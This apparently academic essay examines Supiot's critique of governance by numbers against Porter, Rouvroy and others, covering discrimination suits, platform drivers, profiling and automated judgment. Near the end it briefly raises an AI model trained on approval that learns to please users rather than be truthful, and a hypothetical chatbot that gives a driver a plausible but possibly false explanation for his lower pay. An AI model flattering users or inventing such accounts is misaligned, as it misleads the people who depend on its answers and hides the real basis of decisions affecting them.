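Theodore Porter, an American historian of science who was also in the Berlin group, gives another explanation of why numbers spread. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's estimates. Its engineers responded with stricter and more uniform rules of calculation. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, also made calculations but kept more discretion.

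Salais explains that such rules are attractive because people whom officials assess by a fixed procedure cannot complain of bias, and nobody else can accuse them of receiving a favour. Supiot, like Porter, thinks a figure gains authority because it seems to come from no one in particular.

In *The politics of calculation*, Demortain (2019) separates Supiot from Porter. He puts Supiot among the writers who treat numbers as a technology of government, and cites Porter's work on transparency and trust alongside research on numbers as a democratic tool. One can take the contrast further, since Supiot believes that governance by numbers ends in personal dependence, whereas the officials Porter describes calculate to prove that nothing personal influenced their decisions.

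Porter would therefore expect the use of numbers to grow where officials face suspicion, while Supiot would expect it to grow wherever market thinking spreads. The European budget treaty fits Porter's explanation, since it binds governments that do not trust one another's accounts. Supiot better explains the bank in Lyon, whose managers were trying to get more out of their staff and had no obvious need to defend themselves against outsiders.

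Porter's history also raises a difficulty for the adversarial principle. The Corps's opponents repeatedly contested its figures, much as Supiot would wish, yet the Corps ended up doing more calculation under more rigid rules. Salais illustrates the harm rigid rules can do with *Welfare*, Frederick Wiseman's documentary about an American welfare office, in which a clerk can do nothing for a claimant whose case seems just but doesn't fit the rules. Salais suggests the claimant may need decent housing that no landlord will provide, a need that an income test would never reveal.

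Salais wants the people the figures describe to take part from the beginning and to help decide what to leave unmeasured. Supiot would let them contest a number, but Salais would also let them ask whether anyone should produce it, which protects better against the rigidity Porter describes.

### Numbers in a discrimination suit

Demortain points out that people outside government also produce figures, such as residents who count illnesses near toxic waste. Chappe has studied workers who go further and use numbers to enforce the law. French trade unionists developed the "panel method" in suits over discrimination against union members, beginning with a case against Peugeot's Sochaux plant in 1995. François Clerc, a Peugeot worker, refined the method with lawyers. One of them, Emmanuelle Boussard-Verrecchia, helped extend it to sex discrimination cases from the mid-2000s.

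A woman who uses the method compares her pay over the years with the average pay of a group of men who started in a comparable position and have similar seniority. If a gap has opened, the court has grounds to suspect discrimination, and the employer has to justify the difference. On a graph, the two pay lines form a rough triangle, and its area gives an estimate of what she has lost.

Take an invented example. A woman and her comparison group start on the same pay, and the monthly gap grows evenly from 0 to 400 euros over 240 months, or twenty years. Her loss is ½ × 240 × 400 = 48,000 euros. Each side can dispute this figure:

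| Argument | Calculation | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|
| The employer shows that the gap began to open only after five years | ½ × 180 × 400 | 36,000 |
| The employer shows that one highly paid man pulls up the average, and that the median gap reached only 200 euros | ½ × 240 × 200 | 24,000 |
| The woman shows that the gap reached 400 euros after ten years and stayed there | ½ × 120 × 400 + 120 × 400 | 72,000 |

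The employer may also accept that the gap exists but explain it another way, for example by showing that she turned down promotions. If the court agrees, she gets nothing. Chappe reports that the parties fight mainly over who belongs in the comparison group and what explains the result.

The comparison group is a statistical convention in Desrosières's sense, and the parties settled its terms through litigation. Union activists won an important point when the courts asked for men in a "comparable" situation rather than an identical one, because hardly anyone could have found a colleague whose situation was identical.

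The panel method refutes the idea that numbers and law are inherently opposed. It breaks Supiot's rule about exact counting, because the triangle estimates a career that the woman never had. But it is also a very good example of his adversarial principle, since each side can see the figures and challenge them before a judge. Supiot cannot keep both the rule and the principle as they stand, and he should keep the principle.

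Chappe notes that the method works for managers and skilled workers who could have expected to advance, but not for people in insecure jobs or for women in occupations with hardly any men for comparison. It also depends on pay records held by the employer. Lawyers have had to go to court to obtain them, arguing that a fair trial requires equality of arms.

By contrast, Chappe says that the equality index, which the French government introduced after 2018, comes very close to governance by numbers. The index combined several indicators into a score out of 100, which software could calculate. When Chappe wrote, a company that scored below 75 had three years to improve or face a penalty. Unions had little influence over how a company arrived at its score, and the CGT, one of the main French union confederations, complained that a good score was too easy to get.

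A group action accusing another savings bank, the Caisse d'épargne Île-de-France, of pay discrimination involved both kinds of number. Lawyers close to the CGT relied on the detailed pay figures that the bank had to give its unions, and the bank pointed to its index score of 94. Supiot's principle would require the bank to show how it had reached that score.

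## Algorithmic governmentality and the book's use in writing on AI and law

Both sides at least knew the savings bank's score of 94 and could argue about it. Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, and the philosopher Thomas Berns think that organisations can now steer people without showing them any figure. They call this algorithmic governmentality, meaning government through automated profiles drawn from data, without openly stated norms. "Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's term for the ways some people direct the conduct of others. Rouvroy applies the term to companies as well as states, since an insurer or a search engine operator also shapes what people can see and do.

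### From traces to profiles

Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, divide algorithmic governmentality into three stages, which in practice run together. In the first, computers collect and store enormous amounts of data, usually by default and before anyone has decided what it is for. A purchase or a journey becomes a record, detached from the occasion that produced it. People leave such traces without much reluctance because each one reveals so little. They hardly consent in any real sense, since nobody can yet tell them how a company will use the data. The data also looks objective, because nobody meant it as a statement that could be a lie.

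In the second stage, data mining, software looks for correlations and generates hypotheses from the data, whereas a traditional statistician started with a hypothesis and checked it against the figures. The software can do this without an explanation of why two things occur together. Rouvroy and Berns accept correlations as a form of knowledge, but object when people mistake them for causes or decide someone's case on a correlation alone.

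In the third stage, an organisation matches individuals to profiles and acts before they do. For example, a lender refuses credit or an online shop suggests a purchase. Often the organisation makes disobedience unlikely by changing the person's surroundings rather than by giving orders.

This differs from the social statistics of the nineteenth century. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet treated his "average man" both as a description of a population and as an ideal for its members. A profile belongs to one person and changes as that person acts, rather than setting an average for everyone to meet. Rouvroy and Berns admit that this can look more democratic, because software that has no category for a businessman or a cleaner appears to treat them alike. Supporters of automated airport screening make this argument.

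Mistakes do little to discredit such a system. When the aim is to catch every terrorist, its operators can accept any number of false alarms, and each one becomes data for refining the model.

Rouvroy and Berns illustrate this with an airline ticket. A traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa and finds a fare of 180 euros. After half an hour of searching elsewhere, she returns to the airline's site, where the fare is now 230. The software has classed her as a "captive traveller" who needs the ticket, and the sudden rise is meant to frighten her into buying. If she switches to another computer, the fare is 180 again.

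The example illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence about airlines, because Rouvroy and Berns don't name the company and present the figures as a supposition. A fare can also rise because other passengers have bought the cheaper seats. Testing whether browsing history raised the fare would require requesting the same seat at the same moment from computers with different browsing histories.

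### Shared sources

Rouvroy knew Supiot's work before *Governance by Numbers* appeared. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) quotes his 2010 book *L'esprit de Philadelphie* on how belief in numerical images "replaces the contact with the reality" behind them. She cites him in support without examining his argument. She also relies on Pierre Legendre, a major influence on Supiot, for the idea that people reach the world only through language. She and Berns dedicated their article to the memory of Desrosières and thanked him for his suggestions.

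Another shared source is Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine. Supiot opens his essay on governance by numbers with Canguilhem's argument that a living body contains its own norms, whereas a society has to find its idea of justice outside itself. Rouvroy and Berns say that profiles look like a living body's norms, as if they arose from life without anyone laying them down. In Supiot's view, anyone who accepts that profiles arise this way has made the mistake Canguilhem warned against.

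Rouvroy and Supiot also had a colleague in common, the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. Rouvroy presented her ideas at Stiegler's Paris seminar in October 2014, and Supiot lists one of his own essays as the postface to a book that Stiegler edited in 2020.

### Two drivers

An invented case shows where they differ. Nadia and Tom drive for the same ride-hailing company. The company tells Nadia to accept 90% of the rides it offers her. In one week she accepts 171 of 200 offers, nine short of her target. She is a programmed worker in Supiot's sense, because she knows her target and her score and will probably take some bad rides next week to catch up.

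Nadia can also dispute the figure. Suppose 12 of the offers she "refused" arrived while the app was frozen. Without them, she accepted 171 of 188, just under 91%, so she met the target. She could also argue that the 90% target is too high for anyone who wants to drive safely.

The company uses an undisclosed model to predict the lowest fare Tom will accept for each ride, and it sets him no target. One evening, because Tom has often taken low fares late at night, the company offers him 11 euros for a trip that it would have offered another driver for 14. He accepts without seeing the higher fare, and the company feeds his acceptance back into the model. If this happens on 150 rides a month, he loses 450 euros.

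The company announces a norm to Nadia but not to Tom. Not all of Supiot's own cases are like Nadia's, though. The bank in Lyon officially set no target, but its employees could see how they ranked. The most important difference is whether people can see what an organisation is measuring them against.

Rouvroy makes much the same distinction. She says that benchmarking gives people a common language for comparing their merits and needs, and lets them negotiate how these are measured. She thinks it fits the ideal of due process. This was not true of the employees in Lyon, who never negotiated anything, but Rouvroy concedes that she is describing an ideal.

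Rouvroy adds in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique* (2016) that profiling no longer presupposes any convention about what to count. The numbers seem to arise spontaneously from the digitised world. But somebody at Tom's company had to decide what the model should predict and which results to reward, such as an accepted ride at the lowest possible cost. That decision is a convention in Desrosières's sense, and it is also a target, which the company has given to the model rather than the driver. Rouvroy partly recognises this in her 2014 talk, published as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler 2016), where she says that data scientists do sophisticated work to produce supposedly raw data.

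This fits Supiot's thesis better than Rouvroy's. Governance by numbers continues inside the company, where the engineers who adjust Tom's model may well have their own targets to meet.

### Programmed or bypassed

Rouvroy says that neoliberal management produces people who constantly evaluate themselves, as Nadia does when she thinks about her score. Algorithmic government, in her account, produces no kind of subject. It works through alerts that trigger reflexes, as when Tom reacts to an offer on a screen, and people are never asked for their reasons.

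Critics of surveillance worry that people who feel watched will conform in advance. Rouvroy suggests that profiling may reduce this risk, since people cannot adapt to a norm they cannot see. That seems doubtful for drivers. Tom has good reason to guess at the model's rules, compare theories with colleagues and refuse low fares for a week to see whether his offers improve. He would then be thinking hard about a norm, even if he had it wrong. Researchers could test Rouvroy's suggestion by studying whether drivers stop organising their work around the numbers when a company switches from acceptance targets to undisclosed pricing.

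Rouvroy later changed her position. By 2016 she was writing that algorithmic governmentality does produce a particular kind of person, who competes with everyone else and whom organisations can endlessly calculate and compare. This person is hard to distinguish from Supiot's programmed worker.

### What could help Tom

Supiot's adversarial principle works well for Nadia because she knows which number to contest. Rouvroy doubts that disclosure would help someone like Tom as much. She argues that technologies for improving transparency and privacy keep people inside the system, with no time or place to challenge it even if everything becomes visible. When she and Berns wrote, European law already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, but they point out that it covered only personal data and that profiling can also use anonymous data. This gap is limited, because a company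 has to use a known driver's personal data when it applies a profile to him.

Rouvroy wants the law to protect places outside the flow of data where people speak for themselves. Courts are her main example, though she also mentions theatres and laboratories. In court, people explain afterwards what they did and why. Legal procedure is slow, which its critics consider a weakness, but the slowness gives people time to explain themselves. Supiot admires the assemblies of ancient Greece for a similar reason. Each speaker took a sceptre from the centre of the circle and, while holding it, had to speak for the good of the city rather than for his own interests.

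Rouvroy is right that Tom has no obvious occasion to object, but she is too pessimistic about disclosure. He and fifty colleagues could reveal the gap without understanding the model by comparing their offers for similar trips, much as the panel method reveals pay gaps, and a court could ask the company to explain it. A 2024 EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, partly provides for this. Platforms have to tell workers about automated systems that affect their pay and the jobs they receive, and workers can ask for an explanation of a decision.

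Rouvroy's argument exposes a gap in Supiot's principle. A right to contest the numbers is little use to people who do not know that anyone has used numbers about them, so the principle should include a duty to tell them.

### Insurance without averages

Rouvroy gives an example from life insurance. Victims of domestic violence often look for support on online forums. An insurer could search these forums to identify victims and charge them more, or refuse to cover them, because they are more likely to die early. Each customer would then pay for their own risk, but Rouvroy argues that society should share this kind of risk. She and Berns say that perfectly exact pricing would destroy the idea of insurance.

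In Rouvroy's example, profiling threatens the cost-sharing that older statistics made possible. As long as an insurer cannot tell which members will fall ill, everyone has a reason to share the cost. Supiot values solidarity above almost everything else, but his suspicion of statistical averages leads him to underrate how much they have contributed to it. Profiling is a better target for his criticism than averages are.

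### Automated judges and governance by algorithm

Labour lawyers were early to bring *Governance by Numbers* into debates about automation, including Simon Deakin and Nicola Countouris, then of University College London, at the Glasgow workshop in October 2018. According to the University of Glasgow Legal Theory Research Group, Deakin built on Supiot's history of the wish to achieve harmony through calculation. He placed the automation of legal judgment in the tradition of Leibniz and discussed the limits of the idea that the social world can be fully encoded.

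Deakin also told the story of the weavers, who became wage labourers after the owners of capital captured the weavers' shared knowledge and built it into machines. The comparison suits present-day AI better than older legal software. Programmers wrote the older software's rules by hand, whereas a system that learns from past judgments takes over what generations of judges and advocates worked out together. The argument about Leibniz is less decisive, because even if nobody can encode the whole of law, a government might reasonably automate a narrow part of it, such as parking fines.

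In her 2014 talk, Rouvroy gave a more specific reason for concern. Some judges already received computer-generated estimates of the risk that a prisoner would reoffend. A judge who releases someone against the recommendation takes personal responsibility for any further crime, whereas a judge who follows it has an excuse. Judges therefore keep the authority to decide but have a strong motive not to use it, which would be a dethronement of law without any change in the law. Researchers could check how far this happens by counting how often judges depart from the recommendations. Deakin returned to the subject in *Is Law Computable?* (2020), a collection of critical essays on law and AI that he edited with Christopher Markou.

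Countouris extended Supiot's account of how people are steered by targets to cover what the research group's summary calls "governance by algorithm". He said that under Fordism the law divided the workforce into a stable core and a precarious periphery, and that "Uberism" blurs this division, spreading insecurity to all employment. Platforms first try to turn workers into self-employed contractors. They then try to stop the work from counting as labour at all, by treating workers as users of the app that controls them.

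His paper confirms what Supiot says about steering but is harder to reconcile with what he says about ties of allegiance. A company that calls Tom a user keeps control over him but denies that it owes him any protection in return. Supiot could reply that people will demand protection from whoever has power over them, as they did after Rana Plaza. But until platforms provide that protection, their drivers are dependent on them without being in a relation of allegiance as Supiot defines it.

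Some later writers have merged Supiot's idea with Rouvroy's. Malapert (2020), in a student dissertation on algorithmic governmentality and the rule of law, calls algorithmic governmentality an unreasonable form of governance by numbers. He adopts Supiot's fear that technique will subordinate law and applies it to public authorities that use machine learning. The merger is reasonable with respect to that fear, but it hides the difference between Nadia and Tom, who need different remedies. Interest in Supiot as a guide to digital law has continued with *La critique de la gouvernance par les nombres* (2025), an article in the journal *Archives de philosophie du droit* that, according to its subtitle, questions the legal issues of digital technology "with Alain Supiot".

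### Supiot on digital power

Supiot has rarely made AI his main subject. None of the French books, chapters and articles on his May 2026 publication list has the term in its title. He connects governance by numbers with the digital revolution but insists that the practice is much older. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century debate over compulsory inoculation against smallpox, which would have defeated the disease but killed some of the people inoculated. Supiot praises the mathematician d'Alembert for objecting that calculations from imperfect data could not settle a human problem. D'Alembert in fact favoured inoculation and disputed only the calculation, which makes him an even better model for Supiot's principle.

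Supiot's most recent statement on the subject, written with Anne Cheng, a historian of Chinese thought, announced a symposium they held at the Collège de France in June 2026. In the announcement, *Démocratie ou dictature numérique*, Cheng and Supiot (2026) deny that technology determines institutions. They say that cinema, radio and television changed how democracy and dictatorship worked but produced neither. Law, they argue, can respond to the deadliest effects of machines, as it did when it created the social state, and put machines at the service of human beings.

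They also argue that the apparent equality of digital space makes power invisible and unaccountable. This is close to Rouvroy's account of hidden norms, but they mention neither her nor algorithmic governmentality. They cite the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism".

The announcement avoids two faults that critics found in the book. Fayolle had complained that Supiot's history seemed to lead inevitably to the present, but in the announcement Supiot rejects determinism outright. Cheng and Supiot also describe different responses to the same technology. China uses it to monitor and control behaviour, the United States invokes free speech against regulation, and the European Union regulates. On this account the outcome depends on the state, as Desrosières thought, and digital technology has strengthened the state in China, which is hard to reconcile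 with a general withering of the state.

### Systems that answer in words

The symposium included a talk on generative AI by Benoît Sagot, a French computer scientist. The way companies build these systems fits Supiot's thesis well. Engineers train a language model by reducing a numerical measure of its errors. They then adjust it using scores for its answers and compare it with competing models on benchmarks. Supiot's warning about mistaking the indicator for the aim applies directly, because a model trained on people's approval may learn to produce answers that please them instead of answers that are true.

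The thesis fits less well from the user's side, because a chatbot doesn't set its users targets or score them. Rouvroy's account also has trouble explaining chatbots. In 2013 she thought that data was making testimony and other speech about oneself useless, and that signals without meaning were taking over. Companies have since built machines that produce vast quantities of language, and people reply to them in sentences.

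Suppose Tom's company gives him a chatbot that tells him his fares have fallen because demand is low. This gives him a reason he can dispute, but the pricing model set the fares, and the chatbot may only have produced a plausible explanation. Tom still needs the pricing records to contest his pay.

Supiot's ideas about speech are more useful here than his ideas about targets. In *Homo Juridicus* he argued that law gives each person a word that counts, and in his Glasgow lecture he described democracy as a guarantee that people can trust the spoken word. These ideas raise the question of who is bound by a chatbot's statements, which a Canadian tribunal had to answer in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but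 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.
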